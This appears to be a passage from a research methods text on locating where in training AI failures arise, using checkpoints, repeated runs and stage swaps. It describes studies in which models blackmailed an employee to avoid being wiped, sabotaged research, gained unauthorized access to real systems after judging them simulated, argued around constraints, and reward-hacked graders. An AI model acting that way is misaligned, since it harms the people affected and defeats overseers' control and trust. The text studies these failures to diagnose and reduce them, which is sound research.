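The frequency of a failure can also rise and then fall, which violates the first condition. In *EmbodyAgent*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to control a simulated robot arm by writing Python programs. The model completed 14 of 100 test tasks after SFT and 84 after 64 rounds of RL. They ran all 100 tasks after every round and recorded the type of each failure.

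Runtime errors, which crash a program, rose briefly in rounds 6 and 7 and then affected fewer than 5 of the 100 attempts in rounds 11–20. They surged from round 21 and affected 63–69 attempts in rounds 24–32, but the number of completed tasks kept rising through round 26 before falling from 40 to 34. By round 64, errors were down to 14. The surge in errors was too large to be due to chance, though the drop of six tasks could be.

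An evaluator using bisection might find or miss this surge, depending on how they define a bad checkpoint. If more than 10 errors count as bad, the final round is bad, and tests at rounds 32, 16, 24 and 20 would narrow the start of the surge to rounds 21–24 but miss the earlier spike. If the cutoff is 20 errors, the final round is good, so the evaluator would have no reason to begin a search.

Dai and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why errors spread. When a program crashes, the error message stays in the conversation and influences the next program. The reward subtracts 0.05 for each crash, but an attempt that succeeds after three crashes still earns 0.85, while an ordinary failure earns at most zero. RL compares each attempt with the others in its group of eight. If the attempt with three crashes is the only success in its group, RL reinforces everything the model wrote in it,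 including the programs that crashed.

This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one training run with no comparison run. Dai and colleagues attribute the recovery to the penalty for crashes and to safeguards such as ending a training attempt after four crashes. Both had been in place since round 1 and hadn't prevented the surge, so they don't explain why it ended when it did.

Signals recorded during training can also help narrow the search. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced 16 types of fault into RL runs on an arithmetic task, then tried to identify each fault from signals such as the reward, response length and drift from the reference model. Their method scored 86 out of 100 for obvious faults but only 42 for subtle ones.

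### The goblin investigation

Ordinary monitoring didn't reveal the goblin habit in OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's April 2026 account, the habit didn't make a test score collapse or a training metric spike, as some bugs do. The company had to work backward from what users were seeing.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This comparison is correlational, so any difference between the two releases could explain the rise, as could a change in what people were asking about.

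The habit of mentioning goblins grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found 66.7% of the mentions in the 2.5% of responses that came from the Nerdy personality. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have been spread more evenly. But this evidence is also correlational. The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, and people who choose that personality may ask different kinds of questions.

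The strongest evidence of a cause is that the Nerdy reward scored responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, because OpenAI compared responses to the same task and the reward directly shapes what the model learns. But responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and they may have scored higher for that reason. Replacing only the creature words and scoring the responses again would test whether the words themselves raised the score.

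The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without the prompt. The parallel rise is consistent with transfer, but another part of training could have increased mentions in both settings.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This was an intervention on the personality prompt, not on the reward, so it supports the claim that the prompt brought out the habit but doesn't test where the model learned it. A training run without the reward would test that.

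Later experiments on smaller models support the claim that such a habit can transfer. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to teach models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. After training with a generic helpful-assistant prompt, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56% of responses under that prompt and 39% under the others. After training with a playful-mentor prompt, which resembles the Nerdy one, the habit mostly stayed with that prompt, where the rate was about 62 percentage points higher than under the others.

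Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it on the same habit under another prompt. Across three such prompts, the earlier training reduced the average gap from 63.5 points to 4.8.

One experiment tested whether behavior learned in RL under one prompt transfers to others, using coding problems with a grader that the model could trick. Before training, the model never cheated. After training, it cheated on about 50% of problems under the training prompt and 54% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. A reward given under one prompt can therefore change behavior under very different ones.

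The playful-mentor result is consistent with OpenAI's finding of a parallel rise, because OpenAI measured the relative increase. Suppose mentions doubled from 10% to 20% of responses with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.1% to 0.2% without it. Both rates would have risen by the same proportion, but mentions would still be 100 times as common with the prompt.

### Failures passed from one model to the next

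GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did even without that personality. Besides the goblins and gremlins in the model's SFT data, OpenAI found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward for playful style also favors some responses that contain a verbal tic, so the tic becomes more common in the model's outputs. Developers then use some of those outputs as SFT data, which makes the model trained on them more likely to produce the tic. If that model is a new generation, it already has this tendency when its own RL begins.

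A checkpoint series for GPT-5.5 would probably show the inherited habit appearing at SFT. To find the reward that started it, an evaluator would also have to examine the models that wrote the training data. OpenAI doesn't report training GPT-5.5 without the creature examples, so we don't know how much of its habit came from them.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that this kind of reuse could also make later failures spread more widely. If a model has already learned a habit in ordinary conversation, rewarding that habit under one personality may strengthen it everywhere.

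Many failures are harder to find in the data than the one OpenAI could find by searching for the word "goblin". About half of OLMo 3's DPO data paired a preferred response from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on these pairs made a model sycophantic 35% of the time, while swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced the rate to 0.6%.

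Yet the researchers found no examples in the DPO data of a model giving up a correct answer under pressure. Only 11 conversations included a factual correction from the user, and in those the user was usually asking the model to add facts it had missed. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce the sycophancy. A developer who screened this data for sycophantic responses would have found almost nothing. They would have had a much better warning if they had recorded which model wrote each response and tested those models for sycophancy.

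## Repeating and swapping training runs to establish cause

The comparisons so far cover only particular checkpoints, and a second run of the same procedure might produce a model without the failure. A claim about the procedure therefore requires more than one training run.

### One run is one observation

If a gardener gives one plant a new fertilizer and measures it 1,000 times, the result is a very precise height for one plant. Testing one trained model on thousands of items has the same limitation. Suppose the true failure rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the test measures each model with a standard error of 1 point. With R runs, the standard error of the average failure rate is

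√((10² + 1²) / R)

For one run this is 10.05 points. An infinitely long test would only reduce it to 10, whereas three more runs would halve it.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, show that item-level significance can be badly misleading here. They used RL to train Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, then tested whether the model's written reasoning affected its decisions. They counted how many decisions changed when they kept only the first half of the reasoning and when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler. If filler changes more decisions than truncation, the content of the reasoning matters.

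Three runs with the same reward gave gaps of +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points. Each gap was significant under McNemar's test (p = 0.02, 0.0015 and < 0.000001), yet the second had the opposite sign to the others. A second reward, meant to make decisions depend more on the reasoning, gave +8.0, +11.0 and +6.3. The averages are 2.9 and 8.4 points, but the standard error of the difference is about 5.5, so these six runs don't show that the second reward worked.

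None of this matters if the question is only whether one particular model is safe to release, because only the run that produced that model is relevant.

### Twenty runs of the same procedure

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, by Feng, Goodman and colleagues, measures how much repeated runs can differ. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the number puzzle Countdown, using 865 correct solutions and 135 examples that end by admitting failure. From that checkpoint they ran the same RL procedure 20 times, for 300 steps each, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the problems and the sampling of responses. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle.

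They then gave every model the same 20 problems, with 24 attempts at each. The solve rate was fairly stable, between 34.0% and 49.0%. Failure disclosure, the share of failed attempts in which the model admits that it failed, ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. Its standard deviation across runs was 18.5 percentage points, about four times that of the solve rate.

The starting checkpoint disclosed 67.7% of its failures. An evaluator who had only the run with the lowest disclosure rate would see a fall of 42 points and conclude that RL had damaged the model's honesty, while one who had only the run with the highest rate would see a rise of 23 points and conclude that RL had improved it. Either change would look highly significant, because each run's rate comes from roughly 245 to 320 failed attempts. If those attempts are independent, the sampling error is about 3 points.

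Together, the 20 runs support neither conclusion. Their average was 62.8%, which is 4.9 points below the starting checkpoint, with ten runs above the checkpoint and ten below. The standard error is 18.5/√20 = 4.1 points, so the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 4. Under the earlier definitions, failing to disclose would be an amplified failure in ten runs and an inherited one in the other ten.

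Feng and colleagues chose the 20 problems because the starting checkpoint failed them and disclosed the failures, which might have exaggerated the spread in disclosure rates. But on 80 other problems, the rates still ranged from 12% to 88%.

### How identical runs drift apart

Fixing the seed doesn't remove the variation. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the seed and changed only how the software split each batch of 32 responses into smaller pieces for the GPU. The calculation is mathematically the same however the batch is split, but the rounding differs slightly. Across six ways of splitting the batch, disclosure ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. Repeating one setup exactly gave identical results all five times, so a fixed seed can make a run reproducible, but the result is still one draw from a wide range. Giving two versions of a recipe the same seed may therefore do little to make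 the comparison fair, because any change to the recipe alters the updates and can send training down a different path.

Training runs can also diverge late. The researchers saved the complete state of training at step 150 and continued from it ten times, changing only the later sampling. By step 300, disclosure ranged from 11.2% to 88.0% across the ten continuations. This was the widest range in eight such tests, four of which tracked a planted phrase instead of disclosure. The median standard deviation was 10 points. If a checkpoint series from one run shows a failure appearing at step 200, the failure might therefore appear at a different step in another run, or not at all.

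Disclosure probably varied so much because the reward didn't depend on it. To test this, the researchers inserted "Thanks for the question." into half of the fine-tuning examples at random. After RL, the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt showed whether to use the phrase, the model followed the rule perfectly in 19 of 20 runs at step 300, even though the reward didn't depend on the phrase in either experiment. Evaluators will therefore probably need more runs to study a side effect of training than to study the skill that training rewards.

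### Larger models and longer training

Disclosure also varied between runs of larger models, but their ability to solve the puzzles varied more as well. Across 19 runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, disclosure ranged from 0% to 77.0% and the solve rate from 15.0% to 56.1%. Across eight runs of a 32-billion-parameter model, which the researchers prompted, rather than fine-tuned, to report failures, disclosure ranged from 5.6% to 62.8% and the solve rate from 30.2% to 61.9%. These results show that the instability doesn't disappear with size, but they are weaker evidence that honesty is less stable than ability.

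The spread doesn't appear in every setup either. Eight runs with PPO, another RL algorithm, all ended between 67.3% and 81.4%, and small tests with Gemma and Phi models didn't show the same large variation.

The conclusion could also depend on the length of training. When the researchers continued three of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs to step 600, disclosure fell to 3.9%, 0% and 0%, although a broader detector still found admissions in 10–22% of failures. If disclosure fell this far in most runs, the procedure would clearly reduce disclosure by step 600, even though it had no clear average effect at step 300.

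### Reducing the variation

Feng and colleagues reduced the variation with a method they call anchoring, which restores the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but only for incorrect answers in a valid format. On Countdown with the smallest model, anchoring cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 18.9 to 8.9 points and lowered the solve rate by 6.0 points. On a second task, which was to find the shortest route through a grid, the spread fell by 70% and the solve rate fell by 8.3 points.

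Slower learning explains only part of the anchored models' improvement on Countdown. At an earlier checkpoint with a similar solve rate, the unanchored models had a standard deviation of 13.9 points, still well above the anchored models' 8.9.

By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model's solve rate rose by 6.9 points while its spread fell from 28.1 to 9.0 points, though this is a single combination of model and task. Anchoring also raised its average disclosure from 32% to 80%. An evaluator therefore can't add anchoring just to reduce the number of runs an experiment needs, because the anchored recipe may have a different average effect from the one under study.

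### Repeating a run with new seeds

The cheapest way to study a procedure is to repeat the RL stage from the same checkpoint with new seeds. The formula for the number of test items also gives the number of runs:

runs = 7.85 × (standard deviation across runs)² / (shift to detect)²

This assumes 80% power, a 5% significance level and a precisely known failure rate for the starting checkpoint. Comparing two recipes takes twice as many runs of each, because both averages are uncertain. The table uses the 18.5-point spread that Feng and colleagues found, with a small correction for estimating the spread from few runs:

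| Shift in disclosure | Runs to show a change from the starting checkpoint | Runs of each recipe to show a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 110 | 216 |
| 10 points | 29 | 55 |
| 20 points | 9 | 15 |
| 30 points | 6 | 8 |

The solve rate varied much less, so about five runs of each recipe would be enough to detect a 10-point difference. Detecting a 10-point difference in disclosure would take about 14 runs of each recipe if disclosure varied as much as it did in the anchored runs.

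A single run can't show how much scores vary between runs, and even three runs give only a rough estimate. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks comparing datasets for teaching models to reason in Greek before they repeated a run. Three supervised fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every difference between datasets or recipes they had interpreted, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Assuming a standard deviation of 4.4, they calculate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs of each version.

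The limited set of test items shared by the runs is another source of uncertainty. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which accompanied a set of BERT models pretrained with different seeds, proposes a method called the Multi-Bootstrap. It repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test items and recalculates the result each time, so the final interval reflects both sources of uncertainty.

A team without enough compute for full repeats could restart from the middle of a run, which takes half as much compute. But this captures only the randomness after the restart, so it will tend to understate how much complete runs differ.

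### Retraining without the suspected cause

Repeated runs can show that an RL stage tends to cause a failure. To find which part of the stage is responsible, a team can remove the suspected reward or data and train again, keeping everything else the same, including the number of steps. Both versions need several runs. With three runs of each, there are only 20 ways to split the six results into two groups of three, so a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10, even if every run with the suspected reward or data fails more often than every run without it. With four runs of each, the p-value can be as low as about 0.03.

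Feng and colleagues found that a small experiment of this kind can mislead. They suspected that RL was suppressing admissions of failure by accident, because it makes failed attempts less likely when other attempts at the same problem succeed, and the admissions appear in the failed attempts. They therefore shielded the text of the admissions from this effect. In three pairs of runs, disclosure was higher with the shield than without it every time, by 19 points on average. But in two larger experiments on Countdown, with 15 and 20 pairs, the average gains were only about 5 points, and in 20 pairs on the route-finding task there was an average loss of 0.6 points. None of these three later results was distinguishable from zero.

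When a recipe has a consistent effect, a few runs can be enough. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code using different filters on the tests, with three seeds per filter, and found that the choice of tests changed how the models failed but not how often they succeeded. On hard problems, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 61.7% with the strictest filter and 61.6% with no filter, with standard deviations of 0.5 points or less. The strictest filter led to more programs that exceeded their resource limits, consistently across seeds and at both model sizes tested.

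Sometimes a team can't delete a reward because RL would have nothing to learn from. Kirouane and Petrocheilos instead used a control run with random rewards. Their real reward cut the share of answers that ignored the requested format from 24% to 2.5%, while the share stayed flat in the control run. This rules out that RL on those prompts would have fixed the format regardless of the reward. However, random rewards can sometimes change a model's behavior substantially.

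To fix the goblin habit, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the training data. If later models stop mentioning goblins, that alone won't show which change was responsible, so the fix can't substitute for an experiment of this kind.

### Swapping stages between models

Removing a reward tests its effect on one starting model. To learn whether the failure depends on that model, a team can apply the same recipe to a different one. In the full design, the team trains all four combinations of two pretrained models and two fine-tuning recipes.

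Itzhak and colleagues used a method they call cross-tuning, in which they fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B separately on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and Flan, a collection of language tasks. They trained three seeds per combination and scored the resulting 12 models on 32 cognitive biases. They concluded that biases depend more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data, based partly on a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group are closer to each other than to other groups. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretrained model and 0.028 when they were grouped by fine-tuning data. Only the first was significantly better than chance, and it still indicates a weak grouping.

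One bias shows the pattern clearly. People tend to accept a valid argument more readily if they find its conclusion believable. In the table, a positive score means that a model does the same, and a negative score means that it does the reverse:

| | Before fine-tuning | After Tulu-2 | After Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

All six fine-tuned OLMo models had negative scores and all six fine-tuned T5 models had positive ones, whichever data they were fine-tuned on. Neither pretrained model's score differed significantly from zero. From a before-and-after test, one would correctly conclude that fine-tuning introduced the bias, but the swap shows that the pretrained model determined its direction. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a latent tendency that fine-tuning brings out.

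Other biases depended heavily on the seed. Three OLMo models fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, although their accuracy on MMLU was almost identical. The overall pattern across 32 biases is therefore much better evidence than any one bias measured in a single run.

The study is a limited guide to RL because it covers only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The main experiments used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones fixed. That could make it harder for fine-tuning to override the pretrained model, but six Llama 2 and Mistral models that other groups had fully fine-tuned showed the same grouping, so adapters are a less likely explanation for it.

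OLMo-7B and T5-11B also differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining data, so the swap can't show which of these matters. And each pretrained model is itself the product of one run. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models pretrained with different seeds first become more alike and then diverge. Larger models grow closer again later in training, but smaller ones never do. A swap between two base models therefore supports a claim about those models more than one about their pretraining recipes. (The next section covers experiments that change the pretraining side directly, by adding synthetic documents.)

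### When only one combination fails

Suppose a team trains two base models with two RL recipes, using enough runs to know the average failure rates well:

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 5% | 5% |
| Base model B | 5% | 40% |

The company has shipped base model B with recipe 2 and wants to know which one caused the failures. Switching to recipe 1 would cut the failure rate by 35 points, and so would switching to base model A. If we attributed to each the failures that replacing it would prevent, the total would be 70 points, but there are only 35 to explain.

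The recipe and the base model interact here, as training and test format did earlier, and the interaction is 40 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 35 points. The failure needs both the recipe and the base model. Averaging the effect of each change over both rows or both columns would assign 17.5 points to each, but we would learn nothing about these models from that equal split, because when the other three numbers are the same, the split is equal whatever the fourth number is.

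An increase in failures can be divided between the recipe and the base model when their effects are additive. If model A failed 5% of the time under recipe 1 and 15% under recipe 2, and model B failed 25% and 35% of the time, recipe 2 would add 10 points for either model and model B would add 20 points under either recipe. The recipe would then account for 10 points of the 30-point increase from model A with recipe 1 to model B with recipe 2, and the base model for 20.

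A team that tested only base model B would see recipe 2 raise the failure rate from 5% to 40% and might abandon a recipe that works well on model A. The most useful report gives all four rates, so that the team can change either the base model or the recipe, whichever is easier to replace.

Research on random rewards suggests that such interactions are common. Wu and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but did little for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or made it worse. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast between Qwen and OLMo 3. It argues that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts strengthen whatever answers a model already favors, which helps the model if those answers are usually right and harms it otherwise.

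In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring program. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty scoring programs, reports that Llama 3.1 8B resisted hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A flawed reward may cause no visible failure until someone uses it to train a model that finds the flaw.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the model from the data it learns from. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun a further stage of pretraining on higher-quality data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned the answers random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs per combination. Within each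 set, the two checkpoints learned from identical answers and rewards:

| Average gain in accuracy | Earlier checkpoint learns | Later checkpoint learns |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the earlier checkpoint | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Answers from the later checkpoint | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain its advantage. But the evidence in the top row is weak, because one of the 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0% and accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average. The bottom row is more convincing, because its 13.7-point average stays close to 12 points without the best run.

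Establishing an interaction takes many runs because the calculation combines four uncertain averages. If failure rates varied between runs as much as disclosure did, detecting the 35-point interaction in the invented example would take about ten runs per combination, or 40 in all.

### What an evaluator can claim without retraining

Most outside evaluators can't retrain the model they are testing, so they can make claims only about the run that produced it. If they have the training records, they can use them to support a claim about which reward favored the failure in that run.

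Published standard deviations can help them judge how surprising a single result is. If a procedure had no average effect on disclosure but its runs had a standard deviation of 18.5 points, about 95% of runs would land within 36 points of the starting checkpoint. A 25-point drop in one run would then be weak evidence against the procedure. The same drop in the solve rate, which had a standard deviation of only 4.7 points, would be very strong evidence. This reasoning works only if the published figure comes from a similar model, task and algorithm, since the standard deviation of disclosure in these experiments ranged from 4.7 points with PPO to 34.9 points on the route-finding task.

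Released models sometimes provide a rough substitute for a controlled experiment. If several groups have applied similar recipes to the same base model, an evaluator can check whether the failure appears in all of their models, and whether it also appears when the groups start from a different base. Itzhak and colleagues compared Llama 2 and Mistral this way. The groups will usually have changed other things too, so a consistent pattern across many models is much stronger evidence than a difference between two.

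## Failures that reinforcement learning left in place

Base models learn bad behaviors from their training text, and developers rely on later training to remove them. When one of these behaviors remains, RL may not have caused it, but whether RL should have removed it is a separate question.

### Cause and responsibility

Suppose a base model blackmails someone in 60% of test runs, and the rate is still 60% after RL. RL added nothing to the pre-RL checkpoint's rate, so the failure is inherited. But suppose the developer could have cut the rate to 5% by adding suitable training problems to the same RL stage. Then 55 percentage points of that 60% are a failure by omission, because a better version of the stage would have removed them.

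The figure of zero comes from comparing the model with one that had no reinforcement learning, and the figure of 55 comes from comparing it with one that had better reinforcement learning. The second figure, the stage's shortfall, depends on which better version is used for the comparison. Pretraining may also have a shortfall, if filtering its text would have prevented some of the same failures. An evaluator can measure these shortfalls by training alternative models. Deciding which stage should have dealt with the failure also requires knowing what the developer intended each stage to do and what the developer knew at the time.

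OpenAI could remove the reward behind the goblin habit. With a failure by omission, there may be nothing to remove, so the developer has to add training, and the best stage to add it may not be the one where the failure began.

### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which AI models sometimes blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. In one fictional scenario, a model with the goal of serving American interests handled an organization's email and learned that an employee who planned to wipe it was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee canceled the wipe.

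Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for this behavior in Claude 4 models. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Other training, such as for skills, might have produced it as a side effect. Or safety training might have had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

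Claude's developer, Anthropic, concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible for Claude 4's tendency to blackmail. The vast majority of that training consisted of ordinary chat without tools, whereas in the blackmail scenario the model acts as an agent and uses tools. If this is right, the tendency came from pretraining, and safety training failed to remove it because it mostly left out situations of this kind. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights and training data are private.

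In a related test, where the model has an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model behaves worse when it detaches from the Claude character that safety training had shaped. But the same result would appear if skills training had made the model ruthless under every name and safety training had restrained it only under the name "Claude". Testing the same names on a checkpoint from before the skills training would help separate these explanations.

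The baseline for their later experiments is stronger evidence, although they emphasize it less. They gave a base model a small amount of general chat training and no RL, and it blackmailed 65% of the time. The tendency evidently doesn't require an RL stage. However, the chat data came from a production RL run, so an RL-trained model may have passed the tendency on through the data. That seems unlikely for blackmail, but OLMo 3 became sycophantic after training on data with almost no visible examples of sycophancy. To call Claude 4's blackmail inherited rather than amplified, an evaluator would also need the finished model's rate on the same test.

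Lynch, Hughes and colleagues write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that the original experiments found the behavior in models from across the industry, not just Claude. A shared source, such as stories on the internet, would explain this, but so would similar gaps or rewards in different companies' training.

### What a successful repair shows

Kutasov and colleagues tried to change what the model expects of AIs by training the base model further on documents that a language model had written to resemble ordinary pretraining text. Some discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Others were stories about AIs behaving well, though not specifically about blackmail. After the same kind of chat training as before, the best version blackmailed 19% of the time, down from 65%.

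A successful repair doesn't show where a failure began. Documents like those used in pretraining reduced this failure, but so did repairs at later stages in the same study. In one, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Average misbehavior on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to about 1%. Changes to the RL environments, which are the tasks and scoring rules used in RL, also helped.

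The document experiment shows that text of this kind can strongly influence the behavior. A more direct test of the science-fiction explanation would be to pretrain two small models, one without stories about badly behaved AIs, and give both the same later training. The document experiment would also be more convincing with a control group trained on unrelated documents, because the baseline model skipped the document stage. Still, blackmail kept falling as the researchers added documents, up to about 350 million tokens, and models that knew the constitution better blackmailed less. Both results suggest that the content mattered, but the researchers are still unsure what makes the stories effective.

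Training can reduce a model's failures on a test more than it reduces the underlying tendency. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the scenarios. Rerunning only the blackmail test would have made the problem look solved, so evaluators should judge a repair on situations that differ from the ones used to make it.

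Another result raises doubts about whether the gap explanation can be cleanly separated from accidental rewards. When Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that a language-model judge had checked for good behavior, misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing examples by their scores from the reward model used in RL worked even less well. The researchers believe this reward model was poorly calibrated about how to behave in such scenarios.

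They could test whether safety training encouraged blackmail, the explanation they reject, by using the old reward model to score pairs of responses that differ only in whether the model resorts to blackmail. If the reward model scores both responses about equally, safety training merely failed to discourage blackmail. If it scores blackmail higher, safety training could have encouraged it.

### Adding tools to safety training

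If the problem was that safety training covered only chat, making that training look more like agent work should help. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by modifying RL environments in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to get around the model's safeguards. They left the user's message unchanged but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. The model never needed the tools, and a human user was always present.

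Mixing in these environments made the model improve faster on the three misbehavior tests than the simple chat environments alone did. *Teaching Claude Why* describes the reduction as substantial in its introduction and the improvement as small but significant in its results section. The result fits the gap explanation, since the extra tools served only to make the training more varied. It doesn't show how much the tools themselves contributed, because the system prompts changed at the same time. A small improvement also doesn't establish that missing tools were the main reason for a large failure.

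### Improvement in an experimental run

Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether RL would undo the benefits of the documents. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three with constitution documents and one without, and trained all four with RL on environments that target harmlessness. The benefits lasted, and alignment improved during RL even in the version without the documents. The researchers took these results as evidence that neither accidental rewards in safety training nor side effects of other training had caused the blackmail.

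But the experiment can't rule out side effects of skills training, because it left that training out. Suppose the harmlessness environments lower the blackmail rate by 20 points and coding environments raise it by 30. A production run with both would raise the rate by 10 points, even though an experiment with only the harmlessness environments would lower it by 20.

The result is better evidence against accidental rewards in safety training, because the experiment did use safety environments. But it used only some of them, and Anthropic had revised its safety training since Claude 4, so the environments that showed an improvement may not be the ones used to train Claude 4.

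Side effects of this kind appeared in a later experiment, in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on environments that encourage reward hacking. That model attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did. This doesn't establish that reward hacking caused Claude 4's blackmail, but it makes side effects too plausible to dismiss without a test.

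If Anthropic kept checkpoints from Claude 4's original RL run, it could run the blackmail test on them. If the blackmail rate held steady or fell during the run, RL as a whole hadn't amplified the behavior. To find out whether skills training had pushed the rate up while safety training pushed it down, Anthropic would have to retrain without the skills environments. The existing evidence supports the gap as one reason the behavior survived, but there is much less evidence on whether the original run also made it more common.

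### Searching for the origin of biased reasoning

In 2026, Claude models doing cybersecurity exercises gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems after a configuration error left the exercises connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), written by the models' developer, Anthropic, attributes their behavior partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. For example, it may decide that a real website is simulated, so attacking it is acceptable.

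Anthropic looked for the origin of this habit in its training records and found no single root cause. As part of the search, a language model reviewed RL transcripts for cases where the model recognized a constraint, argued its way around it and then acted against it. The table gives the share of all training episodes that it flagged:

| Model | Early in RL | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
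| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The rate fell for two models and stayed roughly flat for the others. Anthropic concluded that there was no obvious sign that RL consistently rewarded biased reasoning. This is reasonable because behavior that training rewards usually becomes more common.

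However, the kind of reasoning seen in the incidents, deciding that a situation wasn't real, could have tripled without visibly changing the total. It appeared in only 0.5% of the flagged episodes from Mythos 5, or roughly one or two in every 10,000 training episodes. By comparison, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for a violation in 42.1% of the flagged episodes.

A separate search addressed this problem by looking for reckless or dishonest actions that the model justified by saying its environment was simulated. These appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in certain kinds of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. In those kinds of tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. This is better evidence that RL did not make the behavior more common, at least in the training tasks.

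A flat rate can also hide a growing tendency if the model has fewer opportunities to show it. Suppose a model gets stuck in 10% of episodes early in training and makes excuses in 30% of those, for an overall rate of 3%. Later it gets stuck in only 5% of episodes but makes excuses in 60% of those. The overall rate is still 3%, although the model is now twice as likely to make excuses when stuck.

Giving every checkpoint the same test avoids this problem. Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios designed to elicit biased reasoning, ran each scenario five times per model, and had a language model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5's average fell from 4.4 early in RL to 1.7 late in RL, and Mythos 5.1's fell from 1.9 to 1.6. Mythos 5 averaged 5.2 midway through RL and about 4.1 at the end.

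These results suggest that RL reduced the habit over the periods measured. They don't establish that the habit existed before RL, because the early checkpoints had already had some RL training. Mythos 5.1 scored 1.9 at its early checkpoint, so most of its advantage over Mythos 5 must have come from something earlier.

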